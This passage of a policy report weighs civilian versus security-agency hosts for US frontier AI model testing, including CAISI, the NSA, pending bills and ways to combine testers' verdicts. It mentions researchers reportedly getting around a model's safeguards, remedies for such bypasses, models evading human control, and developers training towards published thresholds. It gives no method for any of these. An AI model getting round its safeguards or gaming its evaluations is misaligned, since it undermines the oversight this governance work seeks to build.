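Another NIST programme is a reasonable compromise between confidentiality and publication. On July 27, NIST (2026) announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which the Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs separately from CAISI. Outside organisations supply private data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the models on data the developers have never seen. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects the models and data as controlled information but posts the results publicly.

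AITE does not replace the reports that CAISI stopped publishing. Its first tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST warns that scores on so few tasks may not carry over to others. But the same arrangement could work for many tests of dangerous abilities. CAISI could publish the scores, the number of attempts and a general description of the task while keeping the questions and successful attacks secret, though outsiders would still have to trust that the questions were good.

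ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST also released a draft guide in August for organisations that want to design their own AI tests, and asked the public to comment on it. That same summer, the White House restricted what CAISI could publish about national security. NIST's ordinary AI testing work and CAISI's national security work had the same civilian host, so the subject of a test apparently has a lot of influence on whether the public sees the result.

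A security agency would probably publish less than a civilian one. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, argue that security agencies are biased towards secrecy and central control. The NSA's Orange Book is a partial counterexample, but the agency had to publish those criteria because companies needed them to build secure products. Companies have no similar need for the details of a test that measures how well an AI model can hack, because they don't need to build models that pass it.

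### The NSA's power to set and apply the threshold

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. It argues that without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise can catch the agency's errors.

The order's checks are weaker than they look. The Treasury and a depleted CISA share the job of setting the threshold, but both may have to accept the NSA's technical judgement. The director must consult other officials before applying the threshold, but they work for the same president and can't overrule the decision.

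Governments often combine the two jobs, which helps because the people who apply a standard understand why they wrote it. A food safety agency, for example, may set a limit for bacteria and also test for them. But the limit is public, and a company that disagrees with the result can send its own sample to a laboratory. A developer can't do the equivalent with a classified benchmark, so the objection to the NSA's combined role is much stronger.

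Because of that secrecy, Christopher Koopman objected that developers cannot contest the label. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* notes that a developer might not even learn how its model scored. Budd reads the order as letting the NSA's director decide when sharing an assessment is appropriate.

A label with no penalty attached could still affect a company. Customers might worry that the government will restrict the model, and officials could cite the label when they use some other legal power. To contest a result from a faulty test, the developer would need to know at least which kind of task its model had passed. The NSA could tell a cleared employee this without publishing the benchmark, but the order does not require it to.

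### Courts, inspectors and committees

In principle, a developer could ask a federal court to review a decision by either Commerce or the NSA. Under American administrative law, the developer would normally have to show that the decision was final and had legal consequences. A "covered" label alone might fail that test, because the steps that follow are voluntary. Even if a court took the case, the government could ask the judge to examine secret evidence without showing it to the developer, or try to keep that evidence out of the case.

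The table gives the usual routes for reviewing the main hosts.

| Host | Courts | Inspectors and auditors | Main legislative committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in Commerce | Federal courts, for actions with legal consequences | Commerce's inspector general; GAO | House Science; Senate Commerce |
| NSA | The same courts, but secrecy may limit the case | Inspectors general for the NSA, the Defense Department and the intelligence community | Intelligence and armed services committees in both chambers |
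| Nuclear-weapons agency, in Energy | The same courts, with similar limits for secret evidence | Energy's inspector general; GAO | Armed services committees in both chambers |
| White House offices | The same courts, for actions with legal consequences | No inspector general of their own | House Science for the science adviser; homeland security and oversight committees for the National Cyber Director |
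| UK AISI, in the Cabinet Office | High Court, through judicial review | National Audit Office | The Commons committee on public administration |
| GCHQ | Investigatory Powers Tribunal, mainly for complaints about surveillance and human rights | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Intelligence and Security Committee |

The NSA has many overseers, and some of them can see secrets that the House Science Committee cannot, but they do much of their work in private. If the intelligence committees found that the NSA had mislabelled a model, they might be able to make it correct the mistake, but they could have trouble explaining the mistake to the public or to competing developers. Most of these overseers also lack the staff to rerun an AI test. They can more easily check whether an agency followed its rules or used a finding improperly than whether the benchmark measured what it should.

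Citizens also have fewer ways to get records from a security agency. They can request CAISI's records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if Commerce wrongly refuses. The Act also covers the NSA, but a 1959 law lets the agency withhold almost anything about its activities.

### CAISI's directors

Commerce hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI in April 2026. He moved across the country and gave up his shares in Anthropic to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The White House asked him to resign four days later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Washington Post's explanation that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic.

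Having someone from an AI company test its models and those of its rivals raises a real concern about conflicts of interest. But Burns had given up his shares, and the government could have kept him out of decisions about his former employers. The White House was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. If officials removed him because of that dispute, they were punishing a connection to a company they disliked, which is a bad sign for a body that must judge all companies by the same standard.

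His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In his letter, Khanna refers to public reporting that the White House had ousted Fall as well, but he also writes that Fall resigned. A Commerce official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director and was still doing both jobs in November.

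An acting director who also runs the rest of NIST can keep tests going but has little time to defend a small centre in an argument with the White House. Fall's departure is weaker evidence of political interference than Burns's, though the long vacancy may have weakened CAISI just as much.

### Would reporting to the White House help?

Two reported changes, an informal reporting line and a move for three senior officials, would bring CAISI closer to the White House. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that a White House official explained the move by saying the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to the people making decisions about AI.

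Being nearer the White House could have advantages. A director who sees Kratsios or Cairncross every day can warn them about a dangerous model before a written report gets through Commerce. The British institute's letter to Andy Burnham suggests that a prime minister will sometimes listen to evaluators and publicise their warnings. Supporters of the change hope CAISI would also get more money, and it might, although Congress would still have to provide most of it.

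The critics particularly fear that officials would soften findings to please the technology industry, and the history of the June order gives them some grounds. According to the Brennan Center, Trump held back an earlier version that allowed 90 days for testing, and David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, reportedly played a key role. Sacks dropped his opposition once the limit fell to 30 days. Companies can lobby Commerce too, but at the White House they can appeal directly to the president who employs the testers' new supervisors.

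An informal arrangement makes oversight harder. If a finding changed after a phone call from the White House, Commerce's inspector general could question CAISI's staff but would have no authority over the caller. A formal transfer to the Executive Office of the President would at least make clear who was responsible, though that office has no inspector general.

The NSA would not necessarily resist this kind of pressure better. The administration removed some of the NSA's leaders in 2025, and its director can also lose the job at any time. The agency's size, importance to the military and powerful supporters in Congress may make it harder to pressure than CAISI, which has about 30 people, but a law and a secure budget could give CAISI some of the same protection.

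Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, accepts that CAISI is currently too exposed to politics to act as a regulator. He argues that fixed terms for its leaders, protected funding and compulsory written findings could change this. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has called for a law making CAISI a permanent part of NIST. A permanent centre would be harder to abolish, but without rules on who can remove its director, the events of April could happen again.

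### OpenAI's case for CAISI

OpenAI has lobbied for CAISI to keep its role. In June it told administration officials that the centre was important and published a policy paper asking the government to give CAISI more money and responsibility. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, told reporters that CAISI could run sophisticated tests and already had relationships with the leading developers. AI analysts told the Journal that companies might have to change their release plans if they feared security officials would consider a model risky and delay its release.

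OpenAI may well be right about the centre's abilities, but it has an interest in the answer. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. A company could prefer a civilian tester both because it trusts the staff and because the tester has little power over it. OpenAI's request for a stronger CAISI is slight evidence against the second reason, although more money and responsibility would not necessarily include the power to block a release.

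Leicht and Phillips-Robins also consider CAISI the government's best chance of a cooperative relationship with developers. They imagine a company that discovers dangerous biological abilities in its next model when no law requires it to tell anyone. If executives expect the government to respond with a sudden ban, they may keep quiet, and the government will lose time to prepare. Phillips-Robins used to advise the Commerce Secretary and may be inclined to think well of the department, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

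### Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon and Commerce

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk over the company's limits on military use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, called Anthropic's chief executive a liar on social media. Michael now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force.

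According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power. Tom's Hardware reported that two lawsuits were still unresolved in May. The case shows that a court can act against a security department when the department's decision has clear legal effects. It also gives every developer a reason to worry about lending a model to part of the same department. If a company objects to how officials use the model, the department may retaliate against the rest of the company's business.

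Commerce Secretary Lutnick then took the even more disruptive step of telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. He did so on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the executive order. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on June 30, after 18 days.

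According to Rasser, this came about after researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards and Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked the findings, which would have been especially valuable because Amazon competes with Anthropic in AI. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter did not give specific details of the national security concern, and claimed that many publicly available models had a similar weakness.

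The legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules usually cover technology that leaves the country or passes to a foreigner, but a model on an American server stays there when someone abroad types a question to it. Legion LegalTech, a customer that lost access, sued on June 23, arguing that no law gave Commerce this power.

Public accounts don't suggest that CAISI's tests led to the restriction. But CAISI and the export-control bureau both report to Lutnick, so a developer could reasonably ask whether a bad test result might reach the people who can shut its model down. To prevent this, Commerce would need a clear rule about what the bureau may do with test results, much as the NSA would need one to keep findings away from its operators.

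### Do developers fear a security host more?

AI developers' public statements suggest that they prefer civilian testers, but their behaviour is less consistent. In May 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic still had a renegotiated testing agreement with CAISI, which looks like a preference for the civilian tester. However, Anthropic was also supplying Mythos to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, and had worked with the nuclear-weapons agency for years. It was evidently willing to work with security agencies when it accepted the purpose.

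Developers seem to care about several things that don't always go together:

- Use: the NSA could employ an unreleased model or a test finding in its operations, and CAISI has no operations of its own.
- Delay: either host could be slow, but in 2026 Commerce caused the worst interruption to a model that customers were already using.
- Retaliation: the Pentagon and Commerce each took severe action against Anthropic, although allies of the administration have denied that the second was connected to the first.
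- Explanation: CAISI can discuss unclassified results with a developer's ordinary staff, while the NSA may be unable to.

A security agency looks like a worse host than a civilian one for use and explanation. But the record of 2026 gives developers little reason to feel safe from delay or retaliation with Commerce as the host. That evidence comes mostly from one company in an unusually bitter dispute, so other developers may see the risks differently. Even so, a written limit on what officials can do with a test may reassure developers more than a promise to keep the testers in a civilian agency.

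### Joint testing by national institutes

The American and British institutes have tested models together since late 2024, when they examined one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release. NIST announced those tests while CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The two institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot launched the model. Because of how Moonshot hosted it, they could run only a selection of tests, and AISI planned to run more once it could download the model files.

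When two institutes test the same model, each can catch the other's mistakes, and neither government can easily suppress the result. The institutes also don't each have to build everything themselves. The Kimi K3 tests, for example, combined the British simulated network with CAISI's method for comparing models across benchmarks, which CAISI had used in its earlier reports.

A wider group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have tested models in languages from Japanese to Swahili and published shared practices for evaluation. Rasser would like members to eventually recognise each other's security evaluations,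 so that companies don't have to repeat them in each country. He also notes that most of the allied institutes specialise in measurement and lack the model access, computers and security-cleared staff for a full review.

An NSA host would make some of this easier. The agency already exchanges secrets with its counterparts in Britain, Canada and Australia, so it could send them details of a classified test without a new procedure. But the network's other six members are outside the Five Eyes alliance. Documents leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had spied on allied governments, so a French developer would have good reason to hesitate before letting NSA staff examine an unreleased model. The agency can still cooperate with a wide range of countries on defensive advice, as it did with Dutch and Japanese bodies in July 2026, but lending it a model or telling it about an unfixed flaw requires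 much more trust.

CAISI is not a neutral partner either. According to its NIST page, its duties include resisting foreign regulation that it considers burdensome and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A foreign institute might fairly wonder whether those duties affect which findings CAISI shares. A partner can still accept them more easily than an intelligence mission, because it can read CAISI's published results and rerun some of the tests.

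The export restriction did more immediate damage to cooperation than either host's mission. On its face, Lutnick's letter covered foreign evaluators as well as customers, and in September the White House reportedly asked companies to keep new models from British testers. Rasser argues that allies increasingly see such decisions as unpredictable and as weapons. CAISI was a civilian body throughout, but this did not protect its closest partner's access. For British evaluators, a lasting agreement on access to American models would matter more than CAISI's place in Commerce, though one would probably be easier to negotiate with a civilian institute that already shares its methods with them.

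## Which arrangements combine civilian and security testing?

Most people who write about AI testing in the United States want both civilian and security agencies involved, but they disagree about which should be in charge. Their proposals and the arrangements the government has already tried fall into six designs. The designs differ in who runs the tests, who holds the raw results (the model's answers, the prompts that worked and any software flaws it found), who decides what to do about those results, and who can check that decision.

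To compare the designs, suppose a developer plans to release a closed model in 30 days. The company's tests show that the model can break into well-defended networks. The biological results are unclear. The model answers hard questions about pathogens, but nobody knows whether a beginner could make anything with the answers.

Evaluators can run automated tests and do some manual work in a month, but they can't complete an uplift study, which would best answer the biological question. Moving them to a different agency would not change this.

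### A civilian lead with specialists on loan

CAISI already comes close to combining civilian and security testing, with specialists joining its tests through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI holds the raw results, but the developer decides whether to release the model. GAO and the Commerce Department's inspector general can check CAISI's work, as can other scientists when CAISI publishes it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes the most ambitious version, an enlarged centre in the Commerce Department called "CAISI+". Its director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of senior national security officials. The paper argues that improvised consultations with companies cannot replace a permanent team of experts. It estimates that the centre would cost $155 million to $275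 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

CAISI+ would also need a very secure computing facility with no outside network connection, because some tests require the model's files, which foreign governments would like to steal. The paper suggests 128 to 512 advanced AI chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The suggested number may now be too small, since UK AISI has found that a model's measured ability changes with the amount of computing allowed in a test. The paper's goal was full operation by early 2027, but CAISI's budget is still far too small for that.

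*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposes an arrangement that needs no new law. CAISI would test models two or three weeks before release and warn CISA about serious cyber threats. CISA could then use an emergency fund to help governments and companies protect their networks. But CISA's director would first have to find that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", which may be hard to show for a model that nobody has misused yet.

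In the 30-day example, CAISI could start testing for both risks quickly because it already has agreements with the leading developers. It would be slower if it needed secret questions, since it would have to borrow specialists and a secure computer. It would also lack any information the specialists' agencies refused to share. Information would leak mainly through people, because an NSA hacker who spent three weeks with the model would return to the NSA knowing how to use it.

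### A split by risk area

Part of the division of testing work in Biden's 2024 memorandum survives. The NSA leads on classified cyber testing, the Energy Department has the nuclear expertise, and CAISI covers biology and chemistry. Each agency holds its own raw results and answers to its own overseers, so few people outside the White House can check all the results together.

The case for splitting the tests among agencies is that no agency understands every danger. Splitting them also limits how much any one agency can learn for its own purposes, since the NSA, for example, doesn't need the biological results to judge a model's hacking ability.

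In the example, the NSA's director could label the model as covered because of its cyber abilities. CAISI might report that the biological risk was uncertain, and no official would be responsible for deciding what to do about that risk. *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) discusses this gap. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, suggests a rapid response team of evaluators and academics to check biological claims independently. The team could probably help within 30 days, though it could not run an uplift study any faster than CAISI.

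Dividing tests among agencies by subject also works poorly for dangers that span subjects. If a model helped someone hack a company that makes DNA to order, the cyber testers and the biologists might each leave the problem to the other. Even Biden's lapsed 30-day deadline for sharing results would come too late, because the model would already have been released. The developer would also have to spend time arranging access with several agencies. The cyber results would be as exposed to operational use as in any NSA test, though the biological results would be much less exposed.

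### A security lead with civilian consultation

Executive Order 14409 comes close to this design in testing AI for hacking risks. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would extend it to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Under the bill, the NSA would run the reviews and hold the results, following Commerce Department regulations. Congress's intelligence committees could check the NSA's work, mostly in private. Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing is no substitute for government review.

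The NSA would get the model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. According to MeriTalk, a review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. The NSA's recommendations would generally bind the developer, unless the government missed its deadline.

The NSA could probably finish the cyber tests in the example on time. It would need to borrow biologists, and if they remained unsure, the extension could delay the release to day 60. After that, the developer could release the model without an answer. The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but an overworked NSA could let a dangerous model through by missing it.

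Leicht, in *Locked Down*, would divide authority among intelligence agencies, civilian agencies and outside evaluators, partly because Congress can correct a civilian agency's mistakes more easily than a security agency's. Even under the voluntary system, officials who see a model first can slow its release without formally blocking it, and he expects security agencies to draw out evaluations and "call back on Monday instead of Friday". He also thinks classification tends to reinforce itself, because agencies with secret information can always argue that only they are qualified to act on it.

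This design would expose test findings to operational use more than any other would, because the NSA would already hold the findings. The bill's reviews also would not cover the risk of models evading human control.

### Federally funded research centres as assessors

The NSA's director both helps set the threshold for a covered model and applies it. In its October 2026 paper, the Federation of American Scientists proposes putting independent assessors between developers and the agencies that decide. The Defense Department would choose them from existing federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, much as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

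The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money and have no stake in which models get the label. An assessor would probably keep the raw results and send officials a report, though its sponsor could presumably ask to see everything. NIST would publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to a covered model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a civilian alternative, in which Commerce would sponsor a new centre and CAISI would help oversee it. The main attraction is hiring, because a research centre can pay more than a government office and still let its staff publish. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the limit on most government salaries, and senior researchers at least five times as much. Recent centres have taken about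 18 months to set up.

The October paper treats the existing centres as nearly ready, while the national laboratory paper says that the Software Engineering Institute's AI work concentrates on defence and does not meet NIST's need for comprehensive model testing. That assessment may be a little harsh, because a department that wants a new centre has to show that existing ones cannot do the work.

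In the example, an existing centre could test the model's hacking ability if it already had a contract. Handing the results to officials would take up part of the 30 days. The October paper chose its centres for their work on AI and cybersecurity, so they might miss biological risks. Staff who also worked on military projects could use the findings in those projects, although a centre under Commerce would have fewer of them.

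### A new statutory agency

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would have its own classified computers and borrow staff from the NSA and the national laboratories. It would hold the raw results and accredit outside evaluators to validate its findings. He cites the June shutdown of Anthropic's models as evidence that the government needs a better process.

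Every leading model would undergo a 30-day review before release, and the agency would have to explain its conclusions in writing. It could choose a remedy to suit the problem:

- For a narrow way around the safeguards, the developer would fix it and monitor the model.
- If the model gave moderate help to people who wanted to misuse it, the agency could limit access or require better records of its use.
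- If a highly dangerous ability had safeguards that people could get past, the agency could impose temporary restrictions until the developer fixed them.
- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

The government would have to prove its case, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. Companies could go to court. To limit industry influence, Rasser would also stagger the leaders' terms, fund the agency from taxes instead of industry fees, and have GAO review it before Congress decided whether to renew it.

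The example fits this schedule well because the review would run alongside the developer's own testing. If people could get past the cyber safeguards, the agency could restrict the model until the company fixed them. The biological question is harder because an unclear result may not justify a restriction, and the company might then be free to release the model. Protecting developers from arbitrary decisions makes such a release more likely.

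If someone reported a new way around the safeguards on day 28, the agency could run a 72-hour emergency review. Rasser thinks this is feasible because staff would only have to check one claim against results they already had. The NSA could still withhold secrets from the agency, and borrowed staff could share findings with the organizations that lent them. The agency would also be slow to create, since Congress would have to pass a law first.

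According to Transformer, the draft Great American AI Act would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. Leading developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. For example, a company could receive a warning about a model's biological risks and release the model anyway.

Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth. Energy seems the best of the three for testing, given its laboratories, but it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it might have its own reasons to please them. Moving CAISI to the War Department would remove most of the benefit of a civilian host.

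### An industry-funded standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms fund FINRA, which supervises them under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly involved in reviewing a version of FINRA for AI.

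Nguyen discussed the idea in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations with Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, and Kat Duffy, a fellow at the Council. Tabassi sees some advantages. AI companies employ most of the people who know how to test models, and an industry body could use their knowledge and act faster than a government agency. The body would presumably set the standards, test models against them and hold the raw results, while a government department checked its work.

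The article warns that a badly designed body could become a "bespoke intelligence community subsidiary". But if the body excluded the security agencies, the United States might first learn about a dangerous ability from an adversary. Nguyen would involve the agencies from the start because he thinks the first national security crisis would otherwise destroy the body. He also expects foreign spies to try to steal its data.

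Duffy thinks that giving public members a majority on the board would not make the body independent, because some of them may share the industry's interests. She would separate the people who write the safety requirements from those who run the tests, and keep both separate from the funding. This seems a stronger protection than a public majority. She also worries that allies will distrust standards that American companies and officials wrote together.

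Tabassi is concerned about the tests themselves. Medicine had a fairly settled way to test drugs before regulators relied on it, but AI testers have to "build the ruler and use it" at the same time. If a testing body publishes its passing threshold, developers can train towards it and submit a model only when they know it will pass. The public may then take a pass to mean the model is safe.

In the example, the body could start testing quickly, using people who understood the model. But if it used a familiar cyber benchmark, the developer might have prepared for it. The body would know little about secret biological threats unless the government shared that information. Operators would have no direct right to its findings, though details of an unreleased model could leak to competitors who help pay for the testing.

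### The state of the bills

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on June 25. The bill would establish CAISI in law and require a study of whether to move it out of NIST. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it is unhealthy for each new administration to create another agency for the same work.

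The committee's vote was unanimous, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte thinks the bill's $20 million a year is too little. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment, so a larger budget may have a decent chance in the new Congress.

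The draft Great American AI Act would authorise that larger sum from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Obernolte and his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, split the draft into separate bills because it would otherwise have gone to as many as eight committees. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and transparency reports from leading developers, according to Baeza Garcia's (2026) *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

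| Bill | Effect on testing | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Puts CAISI into law, doubles its budget and orders a study of moving it | Approved by the House Science Committee; awaiting a floor vote |
| Great American AI Act | Moves CAISI out of NIST but keeps it in Commerce; licenses private auditors | Discussion draft only; sponsors divided it into separate bills |
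| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Requires outside audits, plans for severe risks and incident reports | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | Requires NSA review before release | In the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees |

In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the package had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December. By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

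Little time remains to pass the bills, because unfinished bills expire with the current Congress and sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next one. The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). None of the four bills would create the full agency that Rasser proposes.

### Duplicated work and conflicting verdicts

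The officials who complained that Trump's order duplicated CAISI's work were partly right, because two sets of negotiations and secure computers are wasteful when one would do. But testing a model twice can be worthwhile, because the second test may catch mistakes in the first. The two teams can share equipment and still reach their own conclusions.

Developers increasingly hire outside evaluators, which raises another worry about duplication. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, told the Associated Press that this leaves government testers with an unclear mission. One answer is that a company can limit what its evaluators see, or stop using them. Government testers also depend on the company's cooperation, under voluntary agreements, but they can use secrets that private evaluators can't.

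Two testers may disagree, so the government needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One tester decides | 20% | 10% |
| A flag from either is enough | 4% | 19% |
| Both must flag the model | 36% | 1% |

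Letting either tester flag a model makes sense if a flag leads only to more testing. If a flag stops a release, blocking almost a fifth of harmless models is a serious drawback, and requiring both testers to agree may be more reasonable for moderate risks. A second tester helps less if both use the same prompts or specialists, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

The testers also need to know who will settle a disagreement, and by when. In 1989, NIST and the NSA allowed themselves 60 days. That would be far too long, because in the 30-day example the model would have been public for a month by the deadline.

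### Assessors who depend on defence contracts

The October paper's assessors would still need money from the Defense Department, though not from developers. The NSA is part of that department, and a laboratory might hesitate to tell the department that an NSA threshold was badly designed. This is a good reason to doubt that such an assessor could provide the outside check the paper calls for.

The laboratories may be less vulnerable than this suggests. Critics have complained that agencies sometimes renew research centres' contracts without properly considering alternatives. That is bad for competition, but a centre that expects renewal has less to fear from delivering unwelcome results.

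Commerce could sponsor the assessor instead, but the assessor would then depend on a department that promotes the AI industry. Two centres with different sponsors might work better, with each required to send its full report to GAO. Congress would also need to stop sponsors from rewriting assessors' conclusions; the national laboratory paper describes earlier complaints of micromanagement at the Energy Department's centres.

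### Can a civilian body refuse a security agency?

A civilian host protects test findings only if it can refuse a request for them. CAISI is poorly placed to refuse, partly because it has little influence even in its own department. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decision to restrict Anthropic's models, although it seems to have tested one of them days earlier.

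Congress could make it easier for CAISI to refuse by barring the use of test findings in operations unless a named official requests it in writing and Commerce approves. A copy of the request could go to the relevant inspectors general and congressional committees. CAISI's staff would then be following the law when they refused, rather than challenging a much larger agency on their own.

The president could still overrule them, but the law could require him to do so personally and tell Congress, as the Computer Security Act did for civilian security standards. Secret intelligence might sometimes justify an exception, and a written procedure would allow for one while leaving a record that someone could check later.

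Such a rule would be less effective for borrowed specialists, who return to their agencies with what they learned and don't need to request it. CAISI could borrow specialists who do not support operations, or have specialists write questions in advance and leave before the model answers. The second option gives up much of the benefit of having an expert present, so CAISI might reserve it for models with the most valuable offensive abilities.

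### How the designs compare

The ratings below are judgements about the designs as their supporters describe them, assuming enough money and staff. Low exposure to operational use is better for a developer that wants its model used only for testing.

| Design | Expertise | Exposure to operational use | Publication | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian lead with specialists on loan | Good: combines AI skill with borrowed security knowledge | Medium: specialists take home what they learn | Fair: most results could be public, but the White House can stop reports | Weak: the White House can remove the director unless a law prevents it | Fast: agreements already exist, though secret tests take longer |
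| Split by risk area | Good within each subject; weak on dangers that cross them | High for cyber, lower for biology: the NSA holds only the cyber results | Mixed: each agency follows its own rules | Fair: pressure on one agency need not affect the others | Medium: tests run in parallel, but access takes several negotiations |
| Security lead with civilian consultation | Very good on hacking; must borrow biologists | High: the NSA holds everything | Poor: the tests and many results are classified | Weak: the NSA has its own use for the models | Medium: 30 days, or 60 with an extension |
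| Research centres as assessors | Good on cyber; less certain on biology | Medium: staff may also work on military projects | Fair: researchers can publish if the sponsor agrees | Fair: no developer money, but dependent on the sponsor | Medium: adds a handover; a new centre takes about 18 months to create |
| New statutory agency | Good: permanent staff, borrowed specialists and outside validators | Medium: borrowed NSA staff take part | Good: the law would require unclassified findings | Good: fixed terms, public funding and court review | Fast once it exists: 30 days, or 72 hours in an emergency |
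| Industry-funded standards body | Very good on AI; weak on secret threats | Low: no operations of its own, unless security agencies gain control | Uncertain: companies may resist embarrassing reports | Weak: the companies it tests pay for it | Probably fast: it can hire and change its rules more easily than an agency |
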